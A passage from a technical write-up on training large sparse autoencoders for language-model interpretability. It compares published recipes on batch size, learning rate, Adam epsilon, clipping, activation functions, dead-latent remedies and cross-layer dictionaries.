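| 32,768 | 82 ms | 5.5 | 25% | 6.9 |
| 131,072 | 299 ms | 5.1 | 100% | 10.2 |

Training is fastest at a batch size of $\sqrt{B_{\text{crit}}\,B_{\text{fixed}}}$, where $B_{\text{fixed}}$ is the batch size at which the per-token work takes as long as the once-per-step work. Here $B_{\text{fixed}}$ is about 4,100 tokens, so the best batch size is about 23,000. The best batch size depends on the cluster layout as well as the SAE. With eight copies of the dictionary on 64 accelerators, combining the copies' gradients adds about 150 milliseconds to every step, which raises $B_{\text{fixed}}$ to about 570,000 tokens and the best batch size to about 270,000.

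### Nobody has published the critical batch size of an SAE

No measurement of the critical batch size for SAEs seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the only direct evidence comes from language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it during the training of the OLMo models and found that it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, with a similar pattern at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training gave the 1-billion-parameter model a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps.

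If SAEs behave the same way, a large batch wastes the most data early in training and hurts short runs more than long ones. But a single critical batch size may not describe an SAE well, because some latents fire on far more tokens than others. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens gets about 800 examples in the example run. At any of the batch sizes above, nearly all of those examples fall in different steps, so a larger batch hardly reduces the number of updates the latent learns from. A latent that fires on commas does so many times in every batch, so doubling the batch size halves its number of updates. The loss mostly reflects common latents, so a critical batch size measured from the loss would probably be too low for rare ones.

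A rough estimate takes almost no extra computation. The squared length of a batch gradient is, on average,

$$|G|^2 + \frac{V}{B}$$

where $G$ is the gradient averaged over all possible tokens and $V$ is the total variance of single-token gradients. The ratio $V/|G|^2$, called the gradient noise scale, approximates the critical batch size. A team that already processes its batch of 32,768 in pieces of 4,096 can record the gradient's length for both sizes and solve for the two unknowns. For a more reliable answer, it could continue from one checkpoint with several batch sizes, adjust the learning rate for each, and compare losses after the same number of tokens.

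### The batch sizes people chose

In April 2024, Anthropic used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 and described them as sizes "we believe to be under the critical batch size". In January 2025, it used the same words for a batch of 32,768. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic gives no measurement in either recipe. Gao and colleagues chose 131,072 expressly for parallelism, saying that large batches are very important for reducing its overhead. DeepMind kept batches of 4,096 for both Gemma Scope releases.

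Batch sizes also vary widely among later projects. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used batches of about a million tokens, mostly on a 135-million-parameter model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Qwen3 models, used 20,480. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which changes how an SAE scores its latents, used 2,048.

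| Source | Batch size | Tokens | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 0.4 or 0.8 billion | 200,000 | 0.00005 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 32,768 | varies | varies | 0.0002 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, most widths | 4,096 | 8 billion | 1.95 million | 0.00007 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, widest | 4,096 | 16 billion | 3.9 million | 0.00007 |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | 131,072 | 40 billion | 305,000 | falls with $n$ |
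| Quirke and colleagues | 1,048,576 | 10 billion | 9,500 | 0.005 (peak) |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 32,000 | 1 billion | 31,250 | – |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | 2,048 | 0.5 billion | 244,000 | 0.00005 |
| chanind-goodfire | 4,096 | 0.5 billion | 122,000 | 0.0003 |

The figure for OpenAI's largest SAE assumes the usual batch size. At 4,096 tokens per batch, the same run would have taken about 9.8 million steps, compared with 244,000 for the example run.

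A setting specified in steps covers a different number of tokens when the batch size changes. Lieberum and colleagues and Quirke and colleagues both raise the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps. Those steps cover 4 million tokens, or 0.05% of training, in Lieberum and colleagues' 8-billion-token runs at DeepMind, and a billion tokens, or a tenth of training, in Quirke and colleagues' run.

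### The same loss at convergence

Gao and colleagues showed on GPT-2 small that batch size hardly affects the loss at convergence, provided the other settings suit the batch size. At fixed compute, they saw a substantial effect. The approximation above predicts both results, because an oversized batch wastes tokens, which matters only if training stops before convergence.

A team that trains to convergence can therefore choose its batch size to suit the hardware, at least on a model like GPT-2 small. This is less certain for the runs that most need large batches. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE never converged, so its final loss probably depended on the batch size. The example run, with 7,600 tokens per latent, may well stop before convergence too.

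Autoencoders that reach equal loss can also learn different latents. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (Ghosh, Frei and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a one-neuron autoencoder trained by plain gradient descent on artificial data. Training reaches a global minimum at every batch size, but the batch size affects which one. When the batch is the whole dataset, the solution is dense and stays close to its random starting direction, so the neuron has learned little. This result may not carry over to autoencoders with a million latents trained with Adam.

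In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied SAEs trained on activations from a small transformer that had been trained on modular arithmetic. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass over the data, but SAEs from different random starts kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. If large SAEs behave the same way, a run with few, large steps could match the loss of a longer run while its latents are still changing.

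### Learning rate

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the parameters. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs a quarter of the rate.

They don't explain the exponent, but Adam's arithmetic suggests a reason. Adam divides its average of a parameter's recent gradients by the square root of its average squared gradient. Suppose a latent fires in only one step out of $M$, with gradient $g$. The average squared gradient settles near $g^2/M$, so each firing moves the parameter by a total of about

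$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2/M}} = \eta\sqrt{M}$$

If the dictionary grows fourfold and $k$ stays the same, the average latent fires a quarter as often, so Adam moves it twice as far each time it fires. Halving the learning rate restores the original step size.

By the same reasoning, the best learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size, because latents fire in more of the steps. Anthropic's default rate rose fourfold between its two recipes while the batch grew 8- or 16-fold. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 2.8 or 4. This supports the rule only loosely, since the activation function and the loss also changed.

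DeepMind used one learning rate for every width from 16,384 to 1,048,576, although OpenAI's learning-rate limit would fall eightfold over that range. DeepMind's choice is compatible with that limit if the rate was low enough for its widest SAEs, but then the narrow ones could probably have trained faster with a higher rate.

The best learning rate also depends on how long training runs. The best rate for training to convergence is about four times lower than the best rate for reaching the lowest loss with a given amount of compute. A high rate lowers the loss quickly but leaves the latents jumping around a good solution instead of settling. A team that tunes the rate on short runs and then trains for much longer is therefore likely to set it too high.

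Within a sensible range, the exact learning rate matters little. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that reconstruction error varied by less than 0.5% across a twofold range of learning rates for dictionaries of 32,768 latents. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, the best learning rate for different layers and parts of the model stayed within a factor of two.

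A learning rate that is far too high makes the loss spike or diverge. If the rate is only moderately too high, the loss levels off early and drops when the rate is lowered, and some latents may die. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about every 2,400 steps, and Adam then moves each of its weights by about $30\eta$. At $\eta = 0.0002$, that is 0.006, while the entries of a unit-length decoder vector of width 4,096 have a typical size of 0.016. One unusual example could therefore turn the latent away from the concept it had begun to represent. Gao and colleagues saw the number of dead latents fall when they lowered the learning rate of an SAE that had been training at the compute-optimal rate, which fits this explanation. A rate that is too low is harder to spot because the loss curve is smooth and still falling when the run ends.

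### Adam's epsilon

Adam adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the square root it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. Normally $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter, so multiplying the loss by 1,000 would leave the updates unchanged. In a large SAE, the gradients can become so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator.

The cause is averaging over the batch. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and its single-token gradients point in unrelated directions, the typical size of its averaged gradient is

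$$g\sqrt{p/B}$$

where $g$ is the size on one token where it fires. With activations scaled to length one, as in OpenAI's recipe, a decoder weight in the example run has a $g$ of very roughly 0.002. For the average latent, the typical averaged gradient is then about $9 \times 10^{-8}$, comfortably above the common setting of $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. For a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, it is about $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks its updates to about a quarter of their proper size. With batches of 131,072, they shrink to 15%.

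OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments and lower for some of its largest runs. By the same estimate, $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ restores the rare latent's updates to 85% of their proper size in the example run. Gao and colleagues found that once $\varepsilon$ was small enough, further tuning helped little. DeepMind and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* kept $10^{-8}$ with their smaller batches.

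An $\varepsilon$ that is too large acts like a low learning rate for rare latents only, so the overall loss may look normal. A team can check for this by multiplying the loss by 1,000 in a short run with gradient clipping turned off. If the training curve changes in any way beyond that rescaling, $\varepsilon$ is interfering.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose total norm exceeds a limit, which restricts how far one unusual batch can move the parameters. Gao and colleagues needed it when training on GPT-4 activations to prevent instability and divergence at higher learning rates, but didn't use it for GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially affected the loss at fixed compute but hardly changed it at convergence, which makes sense if its main benefit is to permit a higher learning rate.

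Anthropic clips gradients to a length of 1 in both recipes. That limit may not suit other teams, because a gradient's length depends on how the activations are scaled. Anthropic scales them to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in the example run, while OpenAI scales them to a length of 1. A gradient is roughly proportional to an activation times an error, and both grow with the scale, so Anthropic's scaling makes it about 4,096 times larger. By a rough estimate, the example run's gradient would have a length of about 20 with Anthropic's scaling, so a limit of 1 would shorten nearly every gradient. With OpenAI's scaling the length would be about 0.005, and the limit would have no effect.

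Sharding adds almost nothing to the cost, since each accelerator only has to contribute the squared length of its own part of the gradient.

Teams can remove some causes of instability. In April 2024, Anthropic noted that the loss at the start of training grew with dictionary size, and suggested that better initialization might make clipping unnecessary. The January 2025 recipe initializes wide dictionaries with much smaller encoder weights but still uses clipping. Unusually large activations, like those at the start of a sequence, are another cause. An activation with 50 times the normal norm can contribute about 2,500 times the usual gradient. The Qwen Team filtered such activations out of the training data for *Qwen-Scope* to keep training stable.

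### Weight averaging and learning-rate decay

Near the end of training, the parameters still jitter with the noise of each batch. Averaging recent parameters or lowering the learning rate reduces this jitter.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI keep a moving average of the parameters in which each step retains 99.9% of the previous value, so it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or 131 million tokens. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the same setting would cover only 4 million tokens. Early in training, the average lags behind the current parameters and performs worse, so in the fixed-compute experiments they evaluated both and took the lower loss.

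Quirke and colleagues get a similar average without a separate copy. They trained some of their SAEs with schedule-free Signum, which uses only the sign of each update and a constant learning rate. They describe its momentum term as equivalent to OpenAI's moving average. They adopted Signum for SAEs whose latents can only be on or off, because nearly all of those latents fell out of use under Adam. Signum would also save memory in a large run, since it stores one average per parameter and Adam stores two, but they don't compare the two optimizers on ordinary SAEs of that size.

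OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on whether to decay the learning rate. Both of Anthropic's recipes lower it steadily to zero over the last 20% of training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept it constant after trying several decay schedules, none of which consistently reduced the tokens needed to converge. *Size Doesn't Matter* describes its recipe as matching OpenAI's except in how it scores and selects latents, but it also decays the learning rate over the last 20% of training and uses a batch 1/64 the size of OpenAI's.

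The disagreement may come from the teams' different goals. OpenAI tested how soon an SAE stops improving, and its moving average already removed much of the jitter. Anthropic fixes the number of steps in advance, so it can keep the learning rate high for most of the run, then lower it to let the latents settle. For the example run, which has a fixed budget and may not converge, decaying the rate over the last 49,000 steps is safer. Decay would also remove some of the jitter without the extra memory that OpenAI's moving average needs.

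## Choosing between TopK, JumpReLU and L1, and keeping latents alive

The activation function determines how many latents are active on each token, and so how much work sparse kernels can skip. OpenAI chose TopK and DeepMind chose JumpReLU, while Anthropic moved from ReLU with an L1 penalty to JumpReLU. Hardware seems to have played a modest part in these choices. OpenAI says it chose TopK for quality and convenience. Only DeepMind cites training speed, which it gives as an advantage of JumpReLU.

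### OpenAI's case for TopK

An L1 penalty grows with a latent's value, so it shrinks the values of active latents as well as limiting how many are active. If the correct value on some token is $a$, training minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so every active latent comes out too small. TopK has no penalty and so avoids this effect, called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested this on trained SAEs by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents for each token, then adjusting those latents' values to get the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but did not shift consistently up or down in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two, so TopK must also learn better directions or pick better latents.

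TopK also sets L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, a team has to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the L0 it wants, and SAEs with different L0 are hard to compare. Of OpenAI's reasons for using TopK, this one comes closest to being about hardware, because each extra run in the search uses as much compute as the first.

TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap widened as dictionaries grew. At 32,768 latents, it performed about as well as Gated SAEs, an earlier DeepMind design that computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. TopK latents also had fewer weak, spurious firings. When Gao and colleagues described latents with simple text patterns, the patterns matched a share of firings more than 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly more false positives.

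The main drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of its complexity. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and would rather constrain only the average number. Their SAEs also overfit to $k$, so keeping many more latents than in training made the reconstruction substantially worse. Adding a second loss with $4k$ active latents, at an eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly raised the error at $k$.

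### What a fixed k is worth to sparse kernels

TopK suits sparse kernels well, though OpenAI doesn't list this among its reasons. In the example run, every batch has the same number of active latents, 2.1 million, from the first step, so the program can reserve 12 MiB for its lists once and never has to count the active latents.

SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty usually become sparse gradually. In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic sets the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation. It considers this important for avoiding dead latents. The penalty starts at zero and grows linearly until the last training step.

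With 10,000 active latents in the example run, sparse kernels would slow training down, even though they would cut the arithmetic 5.8-fold, almost the full factor of six. Most of the time in a sparse multiplication goes to reading memory, and each one would take up to 100 milliseconds on eight GPUs, compared with 70 for a dense one. Sparse kernels start to help only below about 7,000 active latents.

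Anthropic doesn't say how quickly L0 falls. If it fell from 10,000 to 100 at a steady percentage rate, it would average about 2,150, and the average step would take about 165 milliseconds. A TopK step takes 82 milliseconds from the beginning, and a dense step takes 431. Sparse kernels would make training 2.6 times faster than dense code, compared with about five times faster for TopK. A program could recover a little of the difference by using dense multiplications until L0 drops below 7,000.

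JumpReLU's backward pass also involves more latents than the active ones counted by L0. Training the thresholds requires gradients for latents whose pre-activations are just below their thresholds, so the program has to list those as well as the active ones.

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues deliberately give up some of TopK's advantage by starting $k$ at the activation width, 4,096, and shrinking it to its final value over the first 10% of training. When $k$ was fixed throughout, some latents did not fire until halfway through the run. If $k$ shrank linearly in the example run, this schedule would add about 10% to the total training time. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which trains one dictionary on two related models, recommends a similar schedule to prevent dead latents, with $k$ falling from 1,000 to 200 over 5,000 steps.

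The table shows how many latents would be active at the start of the example run under each recipe. The two figures of about 500,000 are estimates based on random encoder directions, zero biases and thresholds at or near zero, which let nearly half the latents fire.

| Recipe | Activation function | Active at the start | Final sparsity setting reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | TopK | 64 | at once |
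| He and colleagues | TopK | 4,096 | after 10% of training |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | JumpReLU | 10,000 | at the last step |
| Lieberum and colleagues | JumpReLU | about 500,000 | after 10,000 steps |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | ReLU with L1 | about 500,000 | after 5% of training |

A high initial L0 matters little if it falls quickly. DeepMind's recipe ramps up the sparsity penalty over 10,000 steps, which is only 0.5% of an 8-billion-token run, though L0 may take longer than the penalty to settle.

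### DeepMind's case for JumpReLU

Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU in Gemma Scope because it gives slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. The evidence for better reconstruction comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. After 8 billion tokens, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, often slightly better, and consistently better than Gated. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

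This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, in which TopK beat ProLU, an activation function that also zeroes values below a learned threshold. The difference is probably due to training, since OpenAI trained its ProLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while DeepMind penalised the number of active latents and used a different gradient estimate for the thresholds.

Anthropic researchers Cunningham and Conerly compared Gated and TopK SAEs in June 2024. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, that work found the two similarly interpretable, although TopK had more latents that fire very often. Taken together, the comparisons show that the newer methods clearly improve on plain ReLU with L1, but the differences among them are small and inconsistent. A team can reasonably choose among the newer methods based on its hardware and existing code.

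DeepMind argues that JumpReLU is faster than TopK because it compares each pre-activation with its own threshold, while TopK has to partly sort them. JumpReLU also needs no extra loss for dead latents. In the earlier tests on a Gemma layer, sorting took several times longer, relative to the matrix multiplication, on a TPU (the kind of chip DeepMind uses) than on a GPU. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that an approximate search was much faster and gave similar SAEs, which weakens the argument about speed.

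JumpReLU's advantage also shrinks with sparse kernels, because its number of active latents varies and listing them takes extra work. So JumpReLU is most attractive with dense code, and TopK with sparse code. DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, and its published speeds suggest that it ran dense multiplications, while OpenAI used TopK and wrote sparse kernels. Neither team says that its code determined its choice of activation.

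JumpReLU and sparse kernels can work together. For the Gemma Scope 2 models that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU and used a variant of OpenAI's kernels. They also gave JumpReLU one of TopK's conveniences by setting a target for L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested a similar loss,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2,$$

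and their SAEs ended close to the target. This removes most of the search for $\lambda$.

JumpReLU also makes it easy to penalise latents that fire too often, as Gemma Scope 2 does. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret. In DeepMind's comparison, both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, though never more than 0.06% of the dictionary. Anthropic tried a tanh penalty, which penalises weakly active latents about as much as L1 does but hardly shrinks strong ones. It improved the trade-off between L0 and loss, but Anthropic gave it up in February 2024 because of frequently firing latents. Anthropic used it again, combined with JumpReLU, in its January 2025 recipe, without commenting on the earlier problem.

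### BatchTopK and fixed thresholds

BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest pre-activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, so individual tokens can have more or fewer than $k$ active latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly start-of-text markers, which contain little information.

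In the example run, BatchTopK would keep the same 2.1 million latents per batch as TopK, so the total work for sparse kernels would still be known in advance. Sharding could become simpler, because the accelerators need only one cutoff for the whole batch. Each accelerator could count its pre-activations in many narrow ranges, and an all-reduce of these counts, which take up a few kilobytes, would closely approximate the cutoff.

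Pooling becomes a problem after training because the latents active on a sentence would depend on the other text in the batch, and a batch of one token would turn BatchTopK back into TopK. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They record the smallest positive value that survives in each of several training batches, average these values, and zero every latent below the average. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same reason for replacing pooling with a threshold.

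BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every sparsity level tested on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small by both measures used, reconstruction error and damage to the language model's predictions. On Gemma, it always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU but did less damage to predictions only at $k = 16$. The dictionaries had at most 24,576 latents, and all SAEs used a learning rate about four times DeepMind's, which may not have suited JumpReLU.

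He et al. make a similar switch after ordinary TopK training, choosing a threshold that leaves $k$ latents active on average. Each latent then fires whenever it exceeds the threshold, even when many others are strongly active. This also makes inference easier on a sharded dictionary, because the accelerators no longer have to compare candidate latents. Gao et al. found that a fixed threshold works as well as TopK up to the L0 used in training, but worse beyond it.

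### Dead latents as wasted hardware

If 65% of the example run's latents were dead, they would use 83 of the 128 GiB that training needs and 65% of the encoder's arithmetic.

Templeton and colleagues found that the share of dead latents grew quickly with dictionary size. The table compares their three SAEs with OpenAI's largest.

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
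| Templeton and colleagues | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

When Anthropic went from 4 million to 34 million latents, memory use grew eightfold, but the number of live latents increased only by a factor of 4.3. OpenAI got more live latents from a dictionary half the size of Anthropic's larger one.

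These figures don't fairly compare the two methods. Both teams define dead latents the same way, but one studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the other a late layer of GPT-4. Their training budgets, activation functions and remedies also differ. OpenAI's figure of up to 90% dead without remedies comes from a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show how many latents would have died on GPT-4.

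L1 does not always produce more dead latents than TopK. OpenAI's L1 SAEs had about as few dead latents as its TopK SAEs, or fewer. OpenAI periodically reset dead latents in its L1 SAEs for GPT-2 small and introduced the L1 penalty gradually in those for GPT-4. In April 2024, Anthropic reported fewer than 1% dead latents with its L1 recipe and no trouble up to a few million latents. A month later, essentially the same recipe left 35% of 4 million latents dead on Claude 3 Sonnet, so a low share of dead latents on a small model is poor evidence about a large run.

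Latents die because they stop receiving useful gradients. Under TopK, a latent that never makes the top $k$ gets no gradient, so it cannot recover. Anthropic suspected that latents die under an L1 penalty before they find a useful direction, because each time such a latent fires, the gradient makes it less likely to fire again.

### Tied initialization

Gao and colleagues attribute most of their success in keeping latents alive to combining tied initialization with an extra loss called AuxK. Tied initialization starts each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, and the two can diverge once training begins.

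A likely reason that this works is that a new latent starts out helping. Suppose a latent with a unit decoder vector $d$ fires with value $z$, and $r$ is the part of the activation that the other latents have not explained. The latent changes the squared error by

$$z^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot r),$$

so it reduces the error only if $d \cdot r$ is greater than $z/2$. When the encoder and decoder point the same way, the latent fires on activations that already contain some of $d$, which makes a positive $d \cdot r$ likely. With unrelated random directions, $d \cdot r$ is negative about half the time, and the gradient then pushes the latent toward silence.

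Tied initialization also substantially lowered OpenAI's reconstruction error, and it adds no work to a training step. Anthropic, DeepMind and the Llama Scope team all use it. Anthropic's later version also multiplies the encoder vectors by the ratio of activation width to dictionary size (1/256 in the example run), which keeps the initial reconstruction from growing with the dictionary.

### The AuxK loss

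AuxK gives dead latents a separate task, which is to explain whatever the live ones missed. It works like this:

1. The program records how long ago each latent last fired and flags it as dead after about 10 million tokens. That is 305 steps in the example run, or 76 at OpenAI's usual batch size.
2. The SAE reconstructs the batch as usual, which leaves an error $x - \hat{x}$ on each token.
3. Among the dead latents only, the program selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest pre-activations on that token, typically 512.
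4. The decoder turns these latents into a prediction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
5. The program adds $\alpha\,\|(x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32.

The gradient turns the selected latents toward directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. Once a latent activates strongly enough to enter the ordinary top $k$, it fires and is no longer flagged as dead.

According to Gao and colleagues, AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already computed every pre-activation. AuxK then needs only a second selection and a second set of sparse multiplications. The overhead depends on the size of the dictionary. In the example run, multiplications for 512 extra latents per token would take up to 20 milliseconds, a quarter of the 82-millisecond step. OpenAI chose $k_{\text{aux}}$ as a power of two close to half the activation width, which would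 be 2,048 here and could double the step time. For a 16-million-latent SAE of the same width, the encoder takes 16 times as long, so the same extra work is a small share of the step. The overhead also falls when fewer than $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents are dead.

At large scale, the AuxK loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. A single NaN can spread through the gradients and ruin every parameter in one update, so OpenAI's code set the AuxK loss to zero whenever this happened. Gao and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possible cause is that they normalise this loss separately for each token, which may involve dividing by a very small number.

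Later evidence, mostly from small dictionaries, supports AuxK. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that 82.8% of latents died in a standard SAE with 16,384 latents trained without AuxK at one layer of Qwen3-8B. Almost none died in its main runs, which used AuxK but also had larger dictionaries. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on text embeddings, AuxK reduced dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 at $k = 64$. Without AuxK, raising $k$ from 64 to 256 reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 4%. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses OpenAI's AuxK weight of 1/32 and 10-million-token window.

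AuxK isn't always necessary or sufficient to keep latents alive. He et al. left it out because dead latents were rare in their SAEs of up to 128,000 latents, and DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without it. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), some latents stayed dead despite AuxK when L0 was as low as 15. These latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. According to the paper, this suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

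A live latent may not be useful. AuxK stops helping a latent as soon as it fires, so a latent can stay just above the cutoff by firing about once in 10 million tokens. A team should therefore check the whole distribution of firing rates, and whether the rarest live latents respond to anything recognisable, before it concludes that AuxK has made them useful.

### A penalty on inactive latents

Before AuxK, Anthropic tried a related loss called ghost grads. A bug applied it to every latent at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the results worse. Ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones, and Anthropic dropped them in its April 2024 recipe.

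The January 2025 recipe again gives a gradient to latents that aren't dead, this time on purpose. It charges every latent that doesn't fire on a token:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold, $\pi_i$ its pre-activation and $d_i$ its decoder vector. The published formula has the latent's output in place of $\pi_i$, but we use $\pi_i$ because the output is zero for an inactive latent and Anthropic calls the term the "pre-act loss". The penalty raises an inactive latent's pre-activation until it fires and the reconstruction loss can train it. Unlike AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, the penalty needs no record of which latents are dead.

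The penalty's weight has to be tiny, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in the recipe, because the penalty acts on nearly every latent on every token. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens receives a gradient from the penalty about 10,000 times as often as from the reconstruction loss. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but did not publish the share of latents that were dead under the new recipe.

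The sparse kernels still work with the penalty, even though it would give over a million latents per token a gradient in the example run. The penalty's gradient with respect to $\pi_i$ is the same on every token where the latent is inactive, $-\lambda_P\|d_i\|_2$. The program can therefore sum the inputs over the whole batch once, then subtract for each latent the inputs on which it fired. A sparse kernel can do the subtraction because it involves only active latents. Anthropic doesn't describe its implementation, and a team that copies the formula into ordinary PyTorch code would compute the encoder's gradient densely, which would add 70 milliseconds to every step in the example run.

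## Dictionaries that span several layers

The dictionaries described so far each cover one layer of a language model. A crosscoder covers several layers with one set of latents. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, and the program adds up the latent's scores from all the layers to decide whether it fires. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so the prediction at layer $\ell$ is

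$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

A concept often persists through many layers, and separate SAEs learn a new copy of it at each layer. Merging the copies shortens the chains of latents that researchers trace to explain an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured an average path of 2.3 steps on one prompt with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), compared with 3.7 steps for a separate transcoder at each layer.

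### How the costs grow with depth

The data per token grows in proportion to the number of layers $L$. A crosscoder needs $L$ activations per token, and a CLT needs $2L$ vectors because it uses both the input and the output of every MLP. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) puts the storage for a billion tokens from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 130 TB. That is about twice the example run's 66 TB, for an eighth of the tokens. Running the language model takes no extra compute, since one forward pass computes every layer anyway, but $L$ times as much data must cross the network.

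A CLT's parameter count grows faster, because latents that read at the first layer need $L$ decoder vectors each, those at the second need $L-1$, and so on. With $m$ latents per layer, the decoder has $L(L+1)/2$ blocks, each a matrix of $m$ vectors of the activation width. The table shows the count for 26 layers, the depth of Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Latents | Encoder blocks | Decoder blocks | Vectors per token |
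|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per layer | 26$m$ | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| One transcoder per layer | 26$m$ | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Crosscoder | $m$ | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| CLT | 26$m$ | 26 | 351 | 52 |

The CLT has 377 blocks and the separate transcoders have 52, so the CLT needs about seven times as many parameters for the same number of latents. The crosscoder has as many parameters as the 26 SAEs but only 1/26 as many latents, so each crosscoder latent has to replace many SAE latents.

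*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compared crosscoders with separate per-layer SAEs on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, crosscoders reached a much lower loss. With the same compute, their loss was higher, and at large compute budgets they needed about twice as much compute to match the SAEs. Crosscoders were far better at describing all the layers together with few active latents. Limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers saved compute, but the loss rose steadily as the window narrowed, and no window size gave an especially good trade-off.

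Part of the encoder's computation may be wasted. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers of four small models, then zeroed one layer's input at a time to see how much each latent changed. On average, a latent depended on only about two layers, although its decoder vectors had similar lengths at all eight. Their alternative builds every latent's vectors from a small set of shared components and hides random layers during training. It lowered the squared error by 25 to 50%, but they tested it only at this small size.

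A weakly causal crosscoder uses less compute in its encoder because each latent reads only one layer. The latent reconstructs that layer and all later ones, so the block counts are the same as a CLT's. In the 18-layer tests, it needed three to four times as many latents as a full crosscoder to reach the same loss, but slightly less compute. Since most of its arithmetic is in the decoder, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues thought sparse kernels might make it more efficient than separate SAEs.

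### Anthropic's circuit-tracing runs

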